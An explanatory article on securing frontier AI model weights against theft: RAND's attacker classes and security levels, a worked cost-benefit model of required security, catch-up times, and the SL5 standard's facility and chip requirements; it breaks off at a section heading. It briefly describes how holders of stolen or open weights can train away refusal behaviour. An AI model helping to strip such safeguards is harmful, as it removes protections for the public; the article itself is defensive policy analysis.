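# Matching the Security of AI Model Weights to Model Capability and Lead Time

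## Model weights, the attackers who might steal them, and graded security levels

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model does its tasks well, and afterwards they largely determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, whether or not its developer agrees. Weight security means preventing unauthorized people from getting a copy. Developers, governments and security researchers have argued over how strong this security should be for a model of a given ability, and how early work on it must begin, since about 2023, when the first AI companies promised to strengthen their protection as their models grew more capable.

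### What a thief gains and still lacks

A language model is a very large network of simple units, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Most of what a developer pays for is contained in these weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who has the weights also benefits from the training data and the methods the company's researchers had developed by then. The weights fit into files of a few terabytes, which can be copied like any others. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

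The size of the files helps the defender somewhat, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to spot than a short document. But a developer cannot keep the files offline, because the weights must be on the servers that run the model for customers over the internet, and the company's researchers need them too.

According to RAND, someone who has a model's weights needs only the model's architecture and computing power to use them. A thief might infer the architecture, which is the design of the network the weights fit into, from the structure of the weights. In 2024, RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The thief does not need to do any research first. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes the gain as immediate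 because the new holder can run the model or retrain it for other purposes from the start.

The theft of model weights is dangerous, and more than a commercial loss, because the developer loses control of how the model is used. A company that offers its model over the internet can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's machines. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. A stolen copy keeps this training, but whoever holds the weights can undo it with further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) cites a series of studies in which researchers did this to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, by training them on harmful examples.

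No one can recall the weights once they have leaked. Websites can take down the copies they host, which stops casual users, but a determined user will have a private copy or find another. If the developer later discovers a flaw, it can fix its own service but not the stolen model. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to pose much the same risks as published ones, made worse because closed models are on average more capable than open ones and because a thief has no reputation or legal standing to protect.

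Still, a thief does not become the equal of the company it robbed. Answering one person's questions takes little hardware, while serving millions of people, or running thousands of copies at once, takes a data centre. The staff who built the model stay with their employer. Their absence hardly matters for running the stolen version, but it matters a good deal for building the next one, which requires data, engineers and know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the difference this way: weights let their holder use one particular frontier model, whereas the methods behind them confer the ability to build more. The line is not perfectly clean, because the weights can reveal some of the methods. The theft also yields a single version. As the developer brings out better models, the thief has to steal again, catch up by its own efforts or fall behind. (A rival can also copy part of a model's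 ability through distillation, that is, by training another model on its outputs, without touching the weights at all.)

It is uncertain whether anyone has yet stolen the weights of a leading model. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. But Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025. Both findings can be true if a leak by someone who had received the model legitimately does not count as theft. The lack of known cases is weak evidence about the strongest attackers, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the great majority of the most heavily resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

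### Five classes of attacker

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. Defenses that stop an amateur may barely slow an intelligence service. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC), based on the people, time and money behind a single operation and whatever the attacker already has in place. The figures for each class are rough upper bounds, and each class includes the abilities of those before it.

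| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
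| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
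| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The budgets understate what states can do because they cover only a single operation. An intelligence agency can reuse tools and access that it built up for other purposes, at little extra cost. At OC5, it has built these up over decades. It also has advantages that a criminal group could hardly buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications.

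OC4 and OC5 are classes of operation, and the same country may mount both. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while only a handful of targets face OC5 operations. A developer's exposure to one or the other therefore depends on how much a government wants that particular model.

OC3 is the most mixed of the classes because it groups outside criminals with insiders. An insider is an employee or contractor with legitimate access, such as a senior researcher who works with the model every day, and may neither have nor need hacking skills. RAND grouped the two because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the necessary measures overlap only in part. A state-compromised insider has the same legitimate access but acts for a government, perhaps because it bribed or threatened them, or planted them in the company.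 This combination of access and state backing is much harder to deal with than a lone employee with a grudge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied the theft of research secrets, address planted operatives only at the fourth of their five levels of protection, and concede that such operatives remain difficult to detect at that level.

Another advantage of the stronger classes is the zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The name means that the software's maker has had zero days to respond. Installing updates promptly protects a company only against flaws that makers have already fixed, so it does not stop a zero-day. RAND advises defenders to assume that attackers at OC3 and above may have one, and it assesses that states have many.

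### The five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. Each level is defined by the strongest class that a system at that level should stop. An SL1 system can likely defeat amateurs but, according to RAND, hardly anyone else. An SL2 system can likely defeat most professionals looking for an easy target. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

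The exact wording of the upper three levels matters, because much of the later argument turns on it:

- **SL3:** a system that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats".
- **SL4:** a system that "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions".
- **SL5:** a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations", meaning those mounted by "the top cyber-capable institutions".

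SL4 and SL5 together make up state-level protection, but neither is a guarantee. SL4 defences will likely stop most of a state's ordinary operations, but some could still succeed, and a state able to try more than 100 times a year can keep trying after failures. SL5 offers even weaker assurance, a plausible claim that the system would hold. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

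For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures a system at that level would need. The benchmark is an estimate, based largely on interviews with more than thirty experts, of what it would take to stop the kind of attacker named in the level's definition. A company could implement every measure for SL4 and still lose its weights to an ordinary state operation, in which case it never met the definition of SL4.

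The estimates are also much firmer for the lower security levels than for the higher ones. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed widely about what would stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 are a compromise between these views. The definitions have lasted better than the estimates, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced them unchanged in 2026 when they built a parallel scale for research secrets.

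The scale does not specify which models need which level. RAND wrote that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". Its report describes what would probably stop a criminal syndicate, but not the point at which a model becomes too dangerous for protection of that strength. RAND set aside models whose weights are not critical to protect and noted that the assessment of large-scale risk to society was still a young field, but went no further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise call their own scale descriptive and not prescriptive. It describes what an organisation would probably need to keep a given asset from an attacker of a given strength. Whether the organisation should want that protection depends on the asset, who might target it and where AI is heading, and they decline to judge any of these.

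### How developers came to tie protection to capability

Before RAND published its scale of security levels, AI companies had begun to specify which protections a model's capabilities require. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In its basic form, as he recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a company declares that it is not safe to train a model with certain capabilities unless certain protections are in place. One aim was to use the company's own rule to pressure it to get the protections in place.

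Such a rule depends on a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer has to strengthen the model's protection. A common example is the ability to give novices meaningful help in making biological or chemical weapons. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by tracing the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then identifying the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

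Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The risk levels in these early documents often named the attackers the company meant to keep out, but RAND found no concrete plans for doing so and offered its own security levels as a rough blueprint. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 developers committed to publishing frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, reports that 11 companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's and that these frameworks influenced the EU's AI Act and newer laws in California and New York.

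The frameworks have changed often. Anthropic tied some of its thresholds to a security standard called ASL-3. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy, adding published roadmaps of safety goals and regular risk reports, and by July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a recommended security level for each of its thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it raised the level for misuse risks to what it calls 2+. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that this level is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

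These choices are mostly voluntary, and outsiders have so far had little means of checking whether companies keep to them. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, the attackers named in SL3, while others have made no public commitment on security.

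## What it means for a level of security to be required

The developers' frameworks tie the strength of protection to what a model can do, whereas other dangerous industries tie it to risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A capability threshold includes no such probability. It marks the point at which serious harm becomes possible, but the likelihood of that harm also depends on who is trying to cause it and the obstacles they face.

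Required security is the protection a model ought to have, and it depends on more than the model's capability. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk statistically, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period and notes that a model's risk can change with the conditions of deployment. The same weights may therefore need strong protection one year and little the next.

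### The parts of the calculation

For weight theft, five quantities matter. Call *p* the chance that an attacker tries to steal the weights in a given year, and *q* the chance that the attempt succeeds against the security in place. A successful thief has the model earlier than it otherwise would. Call *T* the length of this head start in months, and *h* the harm that each month of early access does. *T* is the attacker's catch-up time, meaning how long it would need to obtain an equally capable model without stealing this one. The expected harm from theft in a year is then *p* × *q* × *h* × *T*. The fifth quantity is the cost of protection. A higher level of security lowers *q*, so its yearly value is

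*p* × (*q* at the lower level − *q* at the higher level) × *h* × *T*

and on this reckoning the higher level is required when its value exceeds its extra cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attempted theft in a given year is 0.5, and that an attempt succeeds with a chance of 0.4 at the lower security level and 0.05 at the higher (nobody has measured the real numbers). There are then 0.2 thefts a year on average at the lower level and 0.025 at the higher, so moving up prevents 0.175 thefts a year, or about one every six years. If the attacker's catch-up time is six months, each theft does 6*h* of harm, and the higher level prevents about 1.05*h* of harm a year. If the catch-up time is eighteen months, it prevents 3.15*h* a year.

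Now suppose that the higher level costs 2*h* a year, as much as two months of the harm. It is worth having against an attacker eighteen months behind but not against one six months behind, and the break-even point is a little over eleven months. The model's capabilities are identical in both cases. The other quantities can tip the balance as easily:

| Illustrative case | Thefts prevented per year | Value at six months | Value at eighteen months |
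|---|---|---|---|
| The example as given | 0.175 | 1.05*h* | 3.15*h* |
| An attempt is certain every year | 0.35 | 2.1*h* | 6.3*h* |
| An attempt has a yearly chance of only 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.21*h* | 0.63*h* |
| The higher level cuts the chance of success only to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6*h* | 1.8*h* |
| The lower level already holds the chance of success to 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.15*h* | 0.45*h* |

The example assumes at most one attempt a year, which favors the defender. RAND notes that its feasibility scores for attack methods describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. Ten independent attempts a year, each with a 0.05 chance of success, would have about a 0.4 chance of succeeding at least once, which leaves the defender no better off than facing a single attempt at the lower security level.

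Better security can also make an attempt less likely, because an attacker who expects to fail may not try. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) credits earlier work by Ebel and Mitra with separating the spending that deters an attack from the spending that is best for the defender, which may be a different amount. Deterrence adds little in the example because few of the deterred attempts would have succeeded anyway. If the higher level also reduced the chance of an attempt from 0.5 to 0.3, it would prevent 0.185 thefts a year instead of 0.175.

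The policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that strong security burdens a company more by slowing it down than by requiring spending on equipment. Restricting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and dividing up what researchers know means that fewer people look at each problem. A measure that halved the pace of research, or drove researchers to a competitor, would be untenable for a company in a close race. Brundage thinks that most single measures would be far less damaging than this, but that adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive. He also expects the burden to shrink if governments and companies share the work of developing better tools, so a level of security that isn't worthwhile today may become worthwhile even if the threat stays the same.

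The required level of security also depends on whose losses count. Majumdar and Chavan trace the weighing of security spending against expected losses to Gordon and Loeb, a standard reference in the economics of security. A firm that considers only its own losses will buy too little protection for the public. Brundage points out that a theft may never become known, in which case it harms users and national security but not the company. Required security has to account for the harm to everyone, so it will often exceed what a prudent business would choose for itself.

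The weakest part of the calculation is *h*. Ziosi and colleagues regard cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to dangerous technologies under high uncertainty, because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. One alternative they describe is Robust Decision Making, a method from climate and disaster planning in which analysts test each option against many plausible futures. The formula is still useful for this, since it shows how large the harm or how long the head start would have to be for a given level of security to be worth its cost.

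A limit on tolerable risk, like those in aviation and nuclear power, can also give a different answer from a cost-benefit comparison. With an eighteen-month catch-up time, the higher level in the example still leaves 0.45*h* of expected harm a year. A regulator willing to tolerate only 0.3*h* would reject that level, however far its benefits exceeded its costs. The developer would then need stronger security or have to do without the model.

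### What determines catch-up time

Catch-up time depends on the attacker as much as on the model. A state with a strong AI industry may be a few months behind the leader, and stealing the weights would save it those months. A criminal group cannot train a leading model, so without theft it has to wait until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable one or sells access to one with weak safeguards.

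Estimates of lead time vary. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an adversary who stole model weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. Brundage, writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in language models. Both estimates can be right, because an American company's closest competitor may be another American company, while the thief may be a government with much less domestic computing power.

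Progress in methods shortens the time a rival needs to match a model without stealing its weights. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with an eighth of the leader's computing power could match today's model in about two years, provided that it learned of the same improvements. Stealing research methods would help the rival catch up sooner, which reduces the value of guarding the weights.

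The philosopher Toby Ord measures the value of stolen weights in money. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he imagines that the computing power used for training levels off at about the scale of GPT-4, while developers use a hundred times more to run their models. Stealing the weights would then save only the price of training a model of that size, which Ord says has been falling about fourfold a year, and the thief would still face the high cost of running it. This argument is strong for groups without a data centre but weaker for a state, which may care far more about saving months than saving money. Brundage's aim for weight security, to make theft much costlier than recreating the model, has the same limitation, because an attacker in a hurry may pay more to steal a model now than to build one next year.

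The formula also treats every month as equally harmful, although much of the harm depends on how others use the time. The legal and security publication Lawfare describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, suggests ways to use it against cyberattacks, such as preparing the operators of critical infrastructure and building the best models into widely used defensive software before attackers have equally good ones. If defenders do this, the later months of a thief's head start will be less harmful than the early ones, and an eighteen-month lead will do less than three times the harm of a six-month lead. If they do nothing, and the thief needs time to learn what the model can do, the later months may be the worst. The harm also depends on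 whether the thief publishes the weights, which ends the buffer for everyone, or keeps them secret, as a state might do to gain an advantage for itself.

### Harm through theft and harm through the product

People can also do harm with a model by using the product its developer sells, which weight security does not prevent. So *h* in the formula should include only the harm that theft adds, which is the harm a thief could do with the weights minus the harm the same person could have done as a customer.

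The required level of security is harder to judge when a model already helps any customer who asks with some dangerous task. The model's ability may be well past a capability threshold, which seems to call for strong protection, but hardly anyone needs to steal what they can buy for a small fee. At a catch-up time of eighteen months, the higher level in the example is worth 3.15*h* a year, but only 0.63*h* if customers can already do four-fifths of the harm. Some value remains because the developer can't control a thief as it can a customer.

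A developer cannot leave its product unsafe and then justify poor weight security by arguing that theft would add little, because the product itself needs fixing. Once it is fixed, stealing the weights becomes the main way to get the dangerous ability, and the value of protecting them rises back towards 3.15*h*. Improving the product's safeguards without improving weight security therefore makes theft more attractive.

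Distillation also copies a model through the product. It lowers the value of guarding the weights only to the extent that the copy performs as well as the original. Brundage had seen no conclusive proof that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by distilling OpenAI's o1. Even if it did, he notes, R1 performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He expects that attackers will sometimes still want the actual weights.

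### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, and marginal risk is the difference from some baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines in use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they mean. The choice of baseline can change the result greatly, because a model may add a great deal to what people could do with the technology of 2023 but almost nothing to what they can do with other current models.

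*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk as the measure in most cases where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. It adds that the increase should be expressed as an absolute amount, not a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The value of security in the worked example is also marginal, because catch-up time counts only the months before the attacker could have had an equal model anyway.

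The distinction matters most for a model that an open-weight model will soon match. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, which Williams and colleagues quote, allows for lower security in a similar situation. If a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security, "the marginal benefit of higher security is limited". (Anthropic and OpenAI had their own clauses about competitors with weaker safeguards.) The arithmetic in the example supports this, since the higher level is worth only 0.35*h* if an equal open model appears after two months, and nothing after that. RAND similarly says that there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of a model that is itself public.

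However, the open model has to be equal in the ability that matters, not just on average. Williams and colleagues also argue that another company's riskier model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if malicious users know about it, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both models together. They find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Their argument concerns safeguards on products, and only part of it applies to theft. An intelligence service able to steal weights will surely know which open models exist and be able to run them, but it may well gain by combining an open model with a stolen one that has different strengths.

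A developer also has to choose its security level before it knows when the open model will arrive. If the wait is equally likely to be two months or eighteen, the average wait is ten months, and the higher level is worth 1.75*h*. A developer that planned for a two-month wait would greatly understate the value of protection.

Once the open model arrives, there is no longer a case for guarding the closed one, because securing its weights will not reduce the risk. Absolute risk may be higher than ever, since anyone can now download the harmful ability. Money and effort would do more good elsewhere, for instance in the defensive preparations that Toner describes.

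Judging each model by its marginal risk can also hide a gradual rise in total risk. If each of ten successive models raises total risk by 5%, no single increase looks alarming, but the total grows by 63%. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and think it plausible, especially if no regulator is tracking the total.

Developers can also set security too low because of what they expect of each other. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against counting competitors' expected future models in the baseline, because each company might then be reckless partly on the ground that the others will be. Estimates of catch-up time have to count such models, so their results need careful interpretation. Suppose that two companies hold equally capable models at the lower level of security, and one attacker wants either of them. If only one company moves up, the attacker steals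 from the other, so acting alone prevents no thefts. If both move up, together they prevent 0.175 thefts a year. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its recommended levels will be effective only if the whole field applies them. The security a company requires therefore depends partly on the rest of the industry, and a company that calculates only the effect of its own measures may wrongly conclude that it needs none.

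### How likely, and for how long

Even when the calculation calls for protection against states, the requirement still has to specify what counts as protection. RAND's definitions of SL4 and SL5 don't give a probability that the protection will hold or a period over which it must hold. Without both, two people can agree that a model must be secure against a state and mean very different things.

This happened in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, under the post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?* One commenter argued that AI able to speed up AI research tenfold would call for "state proof" security, by which they meant SL5. Another commenter, jbash, who has worked in formal security, replied that nothing is fully state-proof. The first commenter then defined the term as security that would give even a top-priority Chinese effort an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within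 two years. At first jbash took "top-priority" to mean one of the three most important aims of the entire Chinese state, on a level with its own survival. The first commenter meant one of China's three highest-priority cyberattacks that year, or roughly RAND's OC5. Even under this narrower meaning, jbash still thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a constantly used file for two years.

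jbash objects that the defences would not work and that companies would never adopt them. According to jbash, RAND's measures fail to address many standard espionage techniques, and no other measures would suffice either. jbash also argues that companies would not accept isolating the weights from other networks or controlling the whole supply chain, having often seen organisations refuse such a measure, install a much weaker substitute and treat it as equivalent. Outsiders can check the prediction about adoption by watching what developers do, but they have little evidence on whether full SL5 measures would hold, and RAND's own experts disagreed about it. Brundage is more hopeful. He points out that the private keys that protect internet traffic would be worth billions to a thief, yet their holders routinely keep them safe. The comparison is loose, because a key is much smaller than a set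 of weights and using it takes far less computation. He adds that hardly anyone who uses a model, even inside the company, needs direct access to its weights.

The proposed definition is at least clear enough to calculate with. If the risk is the same each year, an 80 to 90% chance of preventing theft for two years means a yearly chance of theft of about 5 to 11%. In the worked example, an attack on the higher security level has a 5% chance of success. If the state attacks once every year, that level just reaches a 90% chance of lasting two years, while the lower level has a 36% chance. If the chance of an attack each year is only 50%, as in the example, the higher level's chance of lasting two years rises to about 95%.

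The right period depends on catch-up time, since the weights need strong protection only while they are ahead of what the attacker could get elsewhere. If the risk of theft were constant, defences with a 40% chance of lasting two years would have almost an 80% chance of lasting six months. So jbash could be right about two years and a developer could still have adequate protection for a model with a short lead. The constant risk is a simplification, though. An OC5 operation may take years to prepare, which would make the early months safer, or the attackers may already be inside the network when training ends, which would make those months much more dangerous.

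The proposer thought that even SL5 might soon be too little, because AI of this kind could provoke attackers to make an unprecedented effort. According to jbash, the security needed, if it exists at all, would more or less shut a company down and leave its leading position to whoever went without that security. When asked what to do instead, jbash preferred to work on limiting the damage after a theft, but doubted that developers would do this either, since they would first have to accept that their defences would probably fail.

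## Why protection has to be in place before training

A developer may calculate that a model needs SL5, but building that level of security could take years, and the model may be finished first. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 manifesto *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that securing weights against states probably takes many years of preparation, so a company that might need such security in three or four years had to begin at once.

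The argument has four premises: nobody can undo a theft, usable weights exist well before a model's release, an intruder already inside a company will still be there when a stronger model arrives, and the strongest defences take years to build. If all four hold, the weights may already have been stolen by the time defences added after the model are in place. Some of the premises have more evidence than others, and the one about intruders has the least.

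### The copy is permanent, the advantage may not be

Companies can repair many security failures. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, and an employee can change a stolen password. Where repair is possible, it makes sense to start with modest defences and strengthen the ones attackers get through. This approach doesn't work for model weights, because once they are stolen, nothing the developer does, including securing the data centre, affects the stolen copy.

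Discovering the theft helps only a little. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret passphrase, and so recognise the model if a thief offered it to the public. This would not recover the stolen model, and the developer could not test a model that a state ran only for its own staff.

A stolen model usually gives an advantage only until the attacker could have built a comparable one, even if the harm done in the meantime is permanent. The exception is a model that speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines a lagging country stealing an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times faster, and getting the same speedup. That country could use the stolen model to build better ones, so its advantage might last even after the stolen model is obsolete.

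Because the theft of model weights can't be undone, it matters when protection begins, but this doesn't determine how much protection a model needs. If others will soon match the model, starting late may do very little harm.

### Weights exist throughout training

During the weeks or months of training, developers save copies of the weights at intervals so that a hardware failure does not destroy all the progress. Each copy, usually called a checkpoint, is a complete model that someone could run, although the early ones perform badly. After the main run, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, tests it, and often uses it internally for a while before the public sees it.

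The weights are on working machines throughout training. OpenAI's *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* explains that researchers cannot train a model unless its weights are on research infrastructure, and that this infrastructure and its credentials are targets for attackers. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the machines have to decrypt them for use. RAND lists five environments that need protection, and three of them (training, research on trained models, and internal use) can expose a model that has not been released to the public.

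Training across several data centres adds to the exposure. NIST, the American standards agency, treats such training as a separate source of threats in its draft guidance, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary of the draft.

A thief has little reason to want the earliest copies of a model's weights. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo says that weights are attractive because stealing them avoids the cost of training. A copy taken halfway through a run reflects only half the computation. If the run costs $200 million, the thief saves at most $100 million and still has to pay for the rest. The thief also needs a data centre, suitable data and enough knowledge of the developer's methods to continue training. A state might manage this, but a criminal group would do better to wait until the run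 is finished.

The value of a stolen copy rises steeply towards the end of training. A copy from the last week of the main run is nearly as capable as the finished model, and it may not yet have been trained to refuse requests, so the thief may have no safeguards to remove. However, some finished models are hardly worth stealing. Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe for making it would do little for China.

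The strongest protection needs to be working by the later part of training, and is less important on the first day. In theory, a developer could start the run in an ordinary data centre and move a saved copy of the model to a secure one for the final weeks. But the secure data centre would have to be large enough to finish the run and ready within weeks or months of the start, so the developer would gain only a little time. That doesn't help if construction takes years.

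### Intruders who are already inside

An attacker who breaks into a company today may find no model worth stealing, but can wait for one if it stays hidden. Banerjee notes that a company that discovers a theft will tighten its security, so the attacker may get only one chance. That gives it a reason to wait for a model that matters. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a scenario of this kind, based on interviews with national security professionals. China watches an American company approach superintelligence, takes what it needs to reproduce the work at home, and then quietly sabotages the company's further progress.

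Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. During an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, company insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher repeated a joke that their employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. These allegations are serious and come from people in a position to hear about thefts, but they don't document any intrusion, and they conflict with the lack of any publicly confirmed theft. The insiders may know of thefts that nobody has made public, or they may be repeating what everyone around them assumes.

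Harris and Harris also give no data on how long intruders remain. The nearest evidence concerns software flaws. RAND finds that many attackers consistently discover zero-days years before anyone reports them, and Aschenbrenner gives an average of seven years before detection. A flaw that lasts seven years lets an attacker return after the company has removed them. That is weaker than a continuous presence, but the result for the developer may be much the same.

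Companies often run new models in new data centres with new credentials, which can cut off an attacker's earlier access, but some kinds of access carry over. Reading office email still leaves an attacker a long way from the weights, but a recruited employee transfers to the new project. Harris and Harris also point to baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power. These chips keep running when the server is switched off, and they can read the firmware that links the hardware to the operating system. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of them, so an attacker who had compromised it would have access to new servers containing its chips as soon as they were installed.

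A developer that doesn't know whether intruders are already in its network should build and inspect a separate environment before it brings in a valuable model, since inspection afterwards may come too late. This is a reason to do the security work first, but it doesn't by itself show that the work takes years.

### What the SL5 standard treats as slow

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security engineers from the leading AI companies, makes the most detailed case for long lead times. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, covers only requirements that a developer must plan years ahead, grouped into facility construction, hardware procurement and organisational capability.

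The design keeps model development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, even more isolated groups of machines, called "weight enclaves", hold the weights. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed.

Rooms with access to protected information must follow rules that American intelligence agencies use for secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that pipes, cables and air ducts do not break. Windows are forbidden except where safety codes require them. Shielding has to contain the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, because a capable state can extract information from them. Racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which cuts signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

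The standard calls for builders to include the shielding during construction as far as practicable, and to consider the outer layers of security when they choose a site and lay out the building. Adding all this to a working data centre would mean opening up walls and rerouting power and cooling around machines in use. Few existing sites are likely to have done part of this work already. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions outside classified settings.

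An AI chip should be able to keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the computer around it. This requires, among other things, a built-in cryptographic identity, memory that the host computer cannot read, and encrypted links to other chips. Manufacturers must include these features before tapeout, when they send the design for production, so a developer that asks for them after the chips are on sale has to wait for another generation. Thiergart and colleagues find that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for memory isolation, and that commercial security models exclude physical attacks. They mention that a developer might get around part of the problem by running only combinations of operations it has verified cannot leak data. This would avoid waiting for the manufacturer but would make the software more complicated.

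The standard sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. A company has to vet enough people to run its systems under this rule. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting will be enough against a top-priority state operation, and say that companies may need government help or even new legal authority. In *Security*, a talk given the year before, Thiergart (2025) judged American clearance procedures too slow for an industry with so many foreign technical staff, so a company cannot just rely on the government's system.

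Researchers must also learn to work differently. The standard caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, with hardware that software cannot override. It leaves the exact rate open, but if the weights fill two terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take about 230 days. The same cap lets through roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a thousand AI agents each writing 25 tokens a second. A company running many more agents would have to process results inside the enclave and send out only summaries. Training across several sites might become infeasible, because the standard bars network connections between enclaves and requires large transfers to go by encrypted physical media. A developer therefore needs to know these limits before it plans the training run.

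*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicts that if a security team simply announced a finished SL5 system, staff would respond with a flood of requests for exceptions, each needed to get something useful done. Replacing outside software with in-house tools is also difficult, because new tools have had fewer users and therefore contain more undiscovered flaws. Aschenbrenner argues that strict security needs cycles of iteration, and that imposing it all at once would slow research much more than building it up gradually.

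### The date of 2028 or 2029

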